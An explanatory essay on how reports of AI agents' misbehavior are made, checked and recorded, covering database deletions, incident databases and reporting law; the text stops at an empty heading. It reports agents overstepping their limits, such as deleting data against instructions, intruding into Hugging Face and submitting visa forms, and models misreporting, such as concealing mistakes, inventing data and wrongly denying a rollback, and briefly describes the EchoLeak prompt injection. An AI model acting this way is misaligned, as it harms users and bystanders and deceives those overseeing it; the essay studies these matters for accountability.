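# Who May Credibly Report an AI Agent's Misbehavior, and How Reports Are Weighed

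## What a report about an AI agent claims

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or the web, as well as producing text. Agents write and run software, move files, send email and buy things. An agent's developer is the organisation that built the model it runs on, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Its operator is the person or organisation that started it and gave it its task and permissions. Often another company sells the operator the tool that connects the model to files and accounts. An outside reporter is anyone who reports an agent's conduct and is neither its developer nor its operator, such as the owner of a website the agent altered or a customer of a firm whose records it erased.

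Reports of agents' misbehavior reach newspapers, public databases, companies and regulators, and the people who receive them seldom know the reporter or have the agent's records. The value of such a report depends first on exactly what it claims.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain-language requests. He then announced on X that the agent had deleted his database, although he had told it to change no code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent's output described the deletion as "a catastrophic error of judgement". The output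 also ruled out a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved version, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

Lemkin was the operator here. If one of those executives had complained about a missing record, they would have been an outside reporter with much less evidence.

### Four claims in one complaint

"Replit's agent deleted my database against my orders" contains four claims: the database was deleted, an AI agent deleted it, the agent was Replit's, and it acted without or against instructions. Any of these can be true while the next is false, so good evidence for one may not support the next.

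The first is usually the easiest to establish, because the owner can look for the data and compare what is left with a backup. People still get the size of a loss wrong. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that automatically gathers AI incidents from the news. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the case as "permanent data loss", but Lemkin's rollback succeeded.

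A report that blames an AI agent for a real loss may be wrong about the agent. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a reality series because the finished season had vanished from a server a month before the premiere. Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had wiped the project. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, stated the agent's involvement as fact in the headline, though TV4 had confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing of any AI. Five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's own investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 is hardly a neutral party, but it was better placed to find out what happened than readers of an anonymous tip. An outsider would need a record of which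 account and which program sent the delete command to settle the question.

A report that an agent misbehaved also makes a claim about whose agent it was. In April 2026 PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database and the backups. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, whose post appears in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, identified the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had sent one command to the cloud provider Railway, whose system wiped the backups along with the database. The summary of Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", which conflates the tool with the model's developer. By the definitions above, Anthropic was the developer and PocketOS the operator, with Cursor and Railway in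 between. A complaint about the model's judgement would go to Anthropic, one about the tool's permissions to Cursor, and one about the handling of backups to Railway.

A report may name the right company without identifying the model. In an August 2026 case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's safety system had switched the session to a different model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. The report needs an account name, an access key or a version label that ties the session to a product and a model.

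Most of the blame depends on the fourth claim, which is also the hardest to establish. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the data community DataTalks.Club, lost 2.5 years of data when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran destructive commands during a server migration. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, which is different from saying the agent disobeyed.

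*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) brought wide attention to a case that InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes in detail. A developer told Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the originals. While clearing that area, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 belonged to the working environment. This clearly broke the instruction, but on this account the agent did not intend to break it, because it had failed to recognise the folders as pointers. Distinguishing a deliberate violation from an accidental one requires the exact wording of the instruction and a step-by-step record of the run.

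Lemkin said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". The Register quotes that line straight after his complaint about a database full of invented people, so "this" may refer to the invented data rather than the deletion.

Agents' own statements can be unreliable evidence on this fourth point, even though they are written in the first person and read like confessions. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, its output described unauthorised commands and "panicking", but the same agent's output was wrong about the rollback, a factual matter. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, caution that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts does not always match the process that produced the action. An explanation that a user extracts afterwards deserves no more trust than that reasoning, and probably less.

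### Incident, near miss and flaw

People also use one word for incidents, near misses and flaws, which are different things. An incident is an event in which an AI system's conduct caused harm or allegedly did so. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw is a repeatable weakness in a system, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

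The Replit case illustrates all three. The deletion was an incident. If a lock had blocked the agent's command, the attempt would have been a near miss. The flaw was that an agent working on unfinished software could reach the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, as The Stack reported, said the company had begun over the weekend to separate development databases from live ones automatically. That change addressed the flaw, which the rollback of the deletion would have left in place.

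The distinction between an incident and a near miss is less clear when the victim recovers everything. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had Claude renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. This seems better classified as an incident, because the deletion took effect and Baude recovered the files only because a copy existed elsewhere, though someone who counts only permanent loss would call it a near miss. The same reasoning applies to Lemkin's rollback.

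An incident happened once, so a checker has to work from whatever traces it left, whereas a stranger can often test a flaw again. Some recipients also treat the two differently. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) sets out the rules of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from AI. Under those rules, a news story about small changes to street signs that fool image-recognition software is classed as an "issue" rather than an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Similarly, a user who had spotted Replit's missing separation a week before the deletion would have had a flaw to report but no incident.

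### Standing, credibility, verification and weight

Anyone who receives a report has four things to decide, and people often confuse them. Standing is the right to have a report received and considered. Credibility is how much the report deserves belief before anyone checks it. Verification means checking the report against evidence that does not depend on the reporter's word. Weight is how much the report should change what the recipient believes or does.

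A person can have standing to report misbehavior but almost no credibility. Wei and Heim note that a Chinese regulation of August 2023 requires providers of generative AI services to create channels through which users can report problems. If a user reports through such a channel only that the agent deleted something last week, without a specific time, session or screenshot, the provider has to accept the report but so far has almost no reason to believe it.

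A server administrator might hold complete but unpublished logs of an agent erasing a client's files, which are far better evidence than the user's, and still be unable to add the case to the AI Incident Database as a new incident. The database requires that someone first publish an account elsewhere, regardless of how good the logs are. This requirement doesn't apply to a "variant", which the database's page for *Incident 1152* explains as a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed.

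Lemkin was a credible reporter. He used his own name, dated his posts and attached screenshots. He also had no visible grudge. The day before the trouble started, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his subscription in three and a half days. None of this verified his report. Masad's response came much closer to verifying it, because Replit could check its own records and had something to lose by agreeing.

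Replit and The Stack disagreed about how much the same story mattered. Replit began changing its product within days. The Stack judged the affair a social media storm in a teacup and faulted Lemkin for accepting the agent's statement about the rollback. Both positions are defensible. The event was a small, reversible loss to one customer, but it was also a sign of a flaw that could reach other customers' live data, which justified a weekend's work.

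### From the witness to the published entry

Lemkin's report started as a series of posts on X. The Register asked Replit for comment and published a story about the posts before receiving a reply. Other outlets followed, some including the company's apology. The AI Incident Database lists five press articles under incident 1152, edited by Daniel Atherton. The entry uses "reportedly" in nearly every sentence, names Replit among the "alleged" developers and deployers, and mentions a similar case with a Google coding agent. Software then classified the case under lack of capability or robustness in a taxonomy of risks and marked it unintentional. Separately, the OECD's monitor took the story from the news and added an AI-written summary.

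Several bodies received the report, sorted it and published it. Most of the checking consisted of journalists asking the company. Incident databases of this kind cannot do much more because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, the data they collect lacks activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. They also cannot follow up with an audit or a penalty, as a regulator could.

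The five articles are also not independent accounts, because they all draw on Lemkin's posts and, in the later ones, on Replit's reply. Corroboration needs someone who saw the event from another position. Wei and Heim give an example from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration keeps a database of reports of aircraft striking wildlife. Staff of its air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

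### Why agents are harder than faulty products

Someone who reports a faulty kettle usually owns it. An inspector can switch it on again, and most of the evidence is on the worktop.

An agent often harms people who never chose to use it. It may edit a stranger's wiki or enter a company's systems, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When PocketOS went down for 30 hours, the car rental firms that depended on it also suffered, but they could see only the outage, not the agent. Wei and Heim compare the problem to pesticides, which can harm consumers far down the supply chain as well as the farm workers who handle them. Reports on pesticides therefore come from workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres, each of which has only some of the information.

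Agents also behave differently from run to run. The developer who lost 48,218 files had given Claude Code eleven recovery tasks, and it completed the first ten without trouble. Someone who repeated the job and saw nothing go wrong would not have disproved his report. According to Ezell and colleagues, investigators need the complete inputs, the exact model and system version, and runtime settings to reconstruct an event properly. These settings include random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices.

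The developer, or whichever company deployed the agent, holds most of those records. A customer of OpenAI who reports a problem can attach a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the logs. The owner of a damaged website has no such ID, only the traces on the site's own server. Even specialists can lack the records they need to diagnose a failure. Ezell and two colleagues tried to diagnose EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Security researchers had reported the flaw and Microsoft had fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

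## Who is allowed to report

The public learned of the mid-2026 agent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, firms that agents had broken into, and government evaluators. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, treats this as a sign of gaps in the law, because several jurisdictions already required developers to report incidents. These sources had seen different parts of what happened, and few of them could have used the same reporting channel.

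### What each reporter can see

A user sees the request, the output and whatever the agent changed in the user's own files. Users want a refund, a restored file or a fix, so they have some reason to exaggerate a loss and leave out their own careless instructions. They usually complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. Some AI developers have no channel for reports of harm. Anthropic gives users of its Claude app and API an email address for reporting safety issues.

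An affected bystander sees the damage but rarely knows whose agent caused it. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not identify the models as its own until 21 July (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). As a technology company, Hugging Face could detect the breach itself, which few bystanders could do. Bystanders may want compensation, but they have no reason to defend the agent's instructions because they didn't give them.

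Independent researchers can build a test, repeat it and find behaviour that ordinary users rarely trigger. They often find a flaw rather than an incident. They gain publications, reputation and sometimes a bounty. Security reports have a well-established route, but reports about a model's conduct often fall outside it. OpenAI, for example, assigns security flaws that outsiders find in its products a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It excludes model behaviour from that policy and directs such reports elsewhere.

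The developer's employees can see logs, test results and internal disagreements. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), staff wrote in emails that they worried the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. An outsider could hardly have reported this, because the complaint was about gaps in the company's own monitoring. Employees who report may be acting from conscience or from a grudge, and they risk losing their jobs in both cases.

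A rival company cannot see a competitor's logs, but it can test the competitor's product and has staff who can interpret the results. Arnold and Llerena note that employees of OpenAI's competitors were among those who asked useful questions in public about the Hugging Face intrusion. A rival profits directly from a damaging report, which is a reason to require it to declare its interest. But that interest is only a weak reason to refuse the report, because a rival's test results are as checkable as anyone else's.

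Government evaluators test models with access that the public lacks. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the tester had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute was therefore the operator. It had the records of the run, but it also had an interest in how people judged its precautions.

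Only the developer can search across everyone's sessions. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The company did not discover one of the four, from January 2026, until August, so even a willing developer may report late. A developer can also gain credit for openness while choosing the wording and timing of its report.

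Another AI system is the hardest reporter to classify. OpenAI has used reasoning models as "AI judges" to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and to assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have been the cause. The company limits this to users whose settings allow it to use their data. Such a monitor can cover far more conversations than OpenAI's staff could read, and a person can read the conversation behind each alert.

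An agent that files reports with outside bodies is more troubling. One of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (ABC News, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their policy memo from Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. It seems better for a person or organisation to submit an AI system's alert as evidence, and answer for it, than to give the system standing of its own.

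### Arguments for restricting and opening standing

A recipient that accepts reports from everyone will receive many irrelevant ones. Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm a system meant for safety problems. Someone has to read each report, so an agency with six staff might spend its week on complaints about slow chatbots and disputed bills. Restricting who can report also makes reporters accountable. Unlike an unknown stranger, who can disappear, a named employee or account holder can answer follow-up questions and may face consequences for lying.

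An AI agent's misbehavior often harms people with no connection to its developer, and the developer may stay silent. OpenAI eventually confirmed that its agents had filled a German wiki with their material. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks. A reporting channel open only to OpenAI's staff and customers would have excluded the people who ran the wiki.

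Much of this disagreement disappears if standing to report does not include a right to an investigation. Receiving a report takes much less work than investigating one, so a recipient can accept reports from anyone and investigate the few that describe serious harm or come with evidence. The recipient must still sort the reports, and that work could grow quickly if agents start submitting them in bulk. This is a reason to ask every reporter for a time, a place and some trace of the event, but not to ask whether they have an account.

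### What other industries found

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their framework describes any reporting system by seven choices. The table lists these choices alongside the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which many specialists regard as the best voluntary system.

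| Dimension | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Mainly aviation staff, reporting to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Chiefly hazards and near misses |
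| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identifying details |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Information sharing, with limits on use in enforcement |

The first choice, whether reports can lead to penalties, constrains most of the others. People will describe their own mistakes more freely if they won't be fined, but a system without penalties does little to hold a company responsible. Few systems get candid reports and also hold companies responsible. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to NASA, which does not regulate them. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975.

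The US rail regulator set up a programme similar to aviation's, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI.

In most industries, one class of reporter submits most of the reports. Manufacturers that are legally required to report submit an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US system for drugs and medical devices. Reports from other people can still include incidents that nobody else noticed. In one emergency-room study, healthcare staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and their families helped identify some. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that products became safer where the public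 could report to a regulator.

The evidence on anonymity is mixed. Fear of reprisal is a main reason people stay silent, and it persists even when reporting is anonymous. But an investigator who cannot contact the reporter may be unable to continue. Confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows the reporter's name but conceals it from everyone else, keeps most of the protection and allows follow-up questions. It works only if the reporter trusts the recipient, which is why NASA's independence from the regulator mattered.

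In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether incidents involving AI agents follow the same pattern. If they do, a channel that accepts only reports of serious harm will miss nearly all the incidents that could have warned of it.

### What the law requires and permits

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. High-risk systems are mostly those used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, or built into regulated products. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A provider would usually not have to report a coding agent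 that wiped a customer's database, because writing software is not a listed purpose.

Article 85 is much more open, since any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the national authority. The complainant doesn't need to have an account with the company or to have been injured. However, the complaint must concern an infringement, and an agent can do damage without its developer or operator infringing the Act. Only natural and legal persons have this right, so an AI agent cannot complain in its own name.

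The Act as adopted applied both articles from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 depends on those rules, but the right to complain does not.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for it. Companies that sign the code, including OpenAI, must send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web observed, a wiki full of agents' text does not fit cleanly into either the cybersecurity or the serious-harm category. OpenAI notified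 EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not then require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must also give the public a way to report these incidents. A report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

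Even lawyers find that last item difficult. GovAI recounts that California officials concluded the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold. The most likely explanation is the statute's definition, which Arnold and Llerena had examined in July. The intrusion injured nobody, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

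The fourth category requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents got round restrictions, but it was unclear from the public accounts whether they had tried to hide this. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks, so an attack on an outside company was arguably not behaviour it was designed to elicit. Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophic risk requirement was the hardest to meet because the financial damage was limited.

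They also object that the law asks for information in the wrong order. Nobody can tell whether an agent deceived its developer without the details that a report is supposed to supply. Telling would be even harder for a bystander, who has fewer details.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting, uses the same definition, as does Illinois's SB 315. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states. Experience with data breaches suggests that such wording matters. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

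GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover the Hugging Face case and probably most of the events that developers have found in their own records. GovAI also recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve. To encourage candour, it would pilot safe harbours, which shield a company from some consequences of reporting early.

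### What developers disclose about themselves

Under a procedure OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company or user intended (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days once it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, although the company may issue an initial notice. Legal and security obligations can delay the release of details. An employee who wants a case published and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

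The procedure, as Fried and Sabin describe it, begins with employees and includes no route for outsiders. A bystander would have to persuade someone inside the company to flag the case, which would then tend to go on the slowest track because it involves a third party. The company makes every decision, including on appeal.

The first six disclosures were nonetheless unflattering, covering models that concealed mistakes, invented missing data and got round restrictions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. The company may have noticed that incident late, as Anthropic did with its January case.

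The procedure depends on employees, so their protection matters. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith through the listed channels. SB 53 legally protects employees whose work concerns critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Journalists are not among the protected recipients. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

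Within weeks of launching the framework, OpenAI parted with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Koch (2026), who supports AI whistleblowers, presents the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The facts don't establish that, since a company may have good reasons to enforce rules on confidential information. But colleagues deciding whether to report something will notice the firings whatever the reason. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the public currently hears about a lab's safety incidents only if the lab chooses to disclose them. Hugging Face is a counterexample because it published first, though it needed OpenAI to learn whose agent was involved.

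The organisations affected by an AI agent's misbehaviour can influence what a report discloses. Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), listed four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. Anthropic did not name the organisations, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It described the effects as minimal.

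The specifics came from a State Department official, who told Axios that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and the official said nobody had compromised its systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic contacted the department on Thursday 8 October. The company had discovered the incidents in late September.

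The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up that month, responded on the Friday by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm and work with the affected organisations. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. The statement included no penalty and no explanation of how the government would enforce the demand, so its legal force is unclear. It does require the developer to tell the affected party, which the state laws mostly do not. This matters because a department with 20 plausible visa forms has little to report until someone tells it that an agent filled them in.

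### Three difficult reporters

Suppose an agent fills a small club's wiki with text, and the club's volunteer administrator has no account with any AI company. The administrator has relevant, first-hand knowledge and can sign the report and attach a server log. Accountability gives no reason to refuse the report, and cost gives only a weak one. Yet Anthropic's address is for users, and OpenAI's framework starts with employees. The EU right of complaint requires an infringement, and California's public channel requires a critical safety incident. The administrator could find an office allowed to receive the complaint, but probably none required to act on it.

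A single public contact point would help. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of chemical spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the responsible agency, so callers do not need to know which agency that is. An AI equivalent could take the administrator's log and ask the likely developers to search their records.

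An anonymous employee's report may be the most relevant that anyone could make, but a false one could do serious damage with nobody to answer for it. Requiring names would prevent many true reports as well as false ones. Anonymity also gives employees little protection inside a company, since perhaps five people attended the meeting that the report describes. A confidential channel run by an outside body works better than either requiring names or relying on anonymity. The employee's identity also matters less if the report cites a specific run or document that an investigator with access could check.

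The third case is an agent running on an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. The developer then has no logs and may never learn that the agent exists. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from device to device. Matias and Zhang criticise New York's law for selecting models by the money and computing power used to train them, although an agent's danger also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where someone deploys it. They want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that host or adapt a model.

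Allowing only insiders to report makes some sense when a company monitors the agent and has employees who might speak up. With an open model, the only witnesses may be the operator, who could be at fault, and the person whose system the agent damaged. Someone has to be willing to take the victim's report, even when it names no company.

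## AI incident databases and the published allegation

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, as long as somebody has already published an account of the event. The volunteer administrator of a damaged wiki could report the damage without knowing whose agent caused it. Atherton and McGregor (2026) write in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm", and its editors do not rule on whether each claim is true. McGregor and colleagues explained in 2022 that, in most cases, the editors' decision depends on whether someone alleges that the event meets the criteria.

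The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model. The database's page *Defining an "AI Incident"* credits safer air travel partly to a shared archive of accidents and incidents. The aviation archive contains flight data and the findings of expert investigators, but the AI Incident Database has no investigators, so it has to use publication as a proxy for credibility.

Requiring a published source may give some assurance that an allegation is credible. People who publish an accusation usually risk their reputation and sometimes a lawsuit, and the accused company can read the account and answer it. The rule also makes the submitter's identity almost irrelevant, because the editors rely on the source and not on whoever sent them the link, so anonymous submissions cause little trouble. A leaderboard on the AI Incident Database's site credits anonymous submitters with 156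 new incidents, second only to the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902.

But anyone can publish. A server administrator with unpublished logs could post them on a blog and submit the post to an incident database the same day. The logs would be no more reliable than before, although strangers could now examine them.

### From a link to an entry

The database advises people to submit an event even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. On the form, they enter the source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. They also mark the event as an incident or an issue, propose a date for it, and enter an existing incident number if the database already covers it.

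Editors prefer to build an entry on a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. Independent journalism with clear sourcing comes next, followed by specialised or local reporting that adds facts nobody else has. A first-hand social media post ranks last, and editors should use one only when there is no other direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. Lemkin's posts about Replit would have been in the last category if The Register and other outlets had not covered them.

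The editors then ask five questions. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system, even if they don't know the exact model? Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the system? Was there actual harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly caused harm? Does at least one source support the essentials?

The test for near harm is narrower than the usual meaning of a near miss, because something outside the system must have prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify. If a lock built into Replit's product had stopped the agent from deleting Lemkin's database, the attempt would probably not have qualified as an incident.

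Next, the editors decide whether the source describes a new event. A second newspaper story, a lawsuit or an apology about the same event goes under the existing incident number as another report. For a new event, the editors write a title and a description of about 500 characters, and name the alleged developer, deployer and victims. They should not guess the developer from a system's style or a company's popularity.

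Entry titles usually include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors have not established the facts themselves. Under the guide, editors should state an event directly once the company has admitted it or a court has made a finding, but they often keep the hedge. In late November 2026 the title of the Hugging Face entry was still "OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation", four months after OpenAI had confirmed the models were its own. Readers therefore cannot use the word to tell a disputed event from a confirmed one.

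If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should pause work on the entry or revise it. They may reclassify or remove it if nothing still supports the AI's involvement. An entry based on the first story about TV4's vanished reality series would have needed this treatment five days later, when the broadcaster's finding of human error became public. Corrections, like the original entries, depend on published information, so if a small company investigates privately and finds that an employee deleted the files, the editors may never hear of it.

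The AI Incident Database lists only two incident editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026, 11 of them in Atherton's group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The database's *AI agent systems* page shows that the numbering had reached at least 1817 by late November. In September, the newest source document on the database's home page was number 7,977. The true totals may be somewhat lower, since editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers.

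### Events that do not fit an entry

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents to find out which ones fit this system badly and why.

Incidents can be hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when they began using the algorithm, and the harm had no obvious end because many children went into foster care. Incidents can also be hard to count, since the editors could reasonably have recorded the scandal as one incident or as one for every family.

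Repeated incidents are another problem. Reports of crashes by the same model of self-driving car often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart, and a chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times. Coding agents also repeat mistakes. The database has separate entries for the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS and for a Google tool that reportedly wiped a user's whole drive, but nobody knows how many similar deletions went unpublished.

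A harm may also be spread so thinly across society that no individual can identify it. One entry concerns an allegation that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether this harmed any particular viewer.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can recover. A developer may know a model's exact configuration and keep it private, and a law could compel the developer to disclose it. But if the log never recorded the relevant step, or if somebody destroyed the log, the information cannot be recovered, whatever the law requires. Even with good logs, deciding whether the harm would have happened without the AI requires a judgement about events that did not occur.

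### How the OECD monitor sorts the news

The OECD's monitor uses software for most of what Atherton and McGregor do by hand. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described the process as of September 2025:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that seem to cover the same event.
2. A small language model filters out events that seem to have nothing to do with AI harms or hazards, and a larger one classifies the rest.
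3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title, summary and other details from three articles, chosen by the rank of their outlets.
5. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. In one case, the OECD monitor's software classified a claim about job losses as an incident even though the information was "unverified and anonymous", according to the software's explanation.

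The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew from about 14,652 incidents and hazards in early May 2026 to about 19,533 in early December, or roughly 23 a day. Many entries describe things that have not happened. Those for 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in global asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit, both classified as hazards.

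### One wiki, three entries

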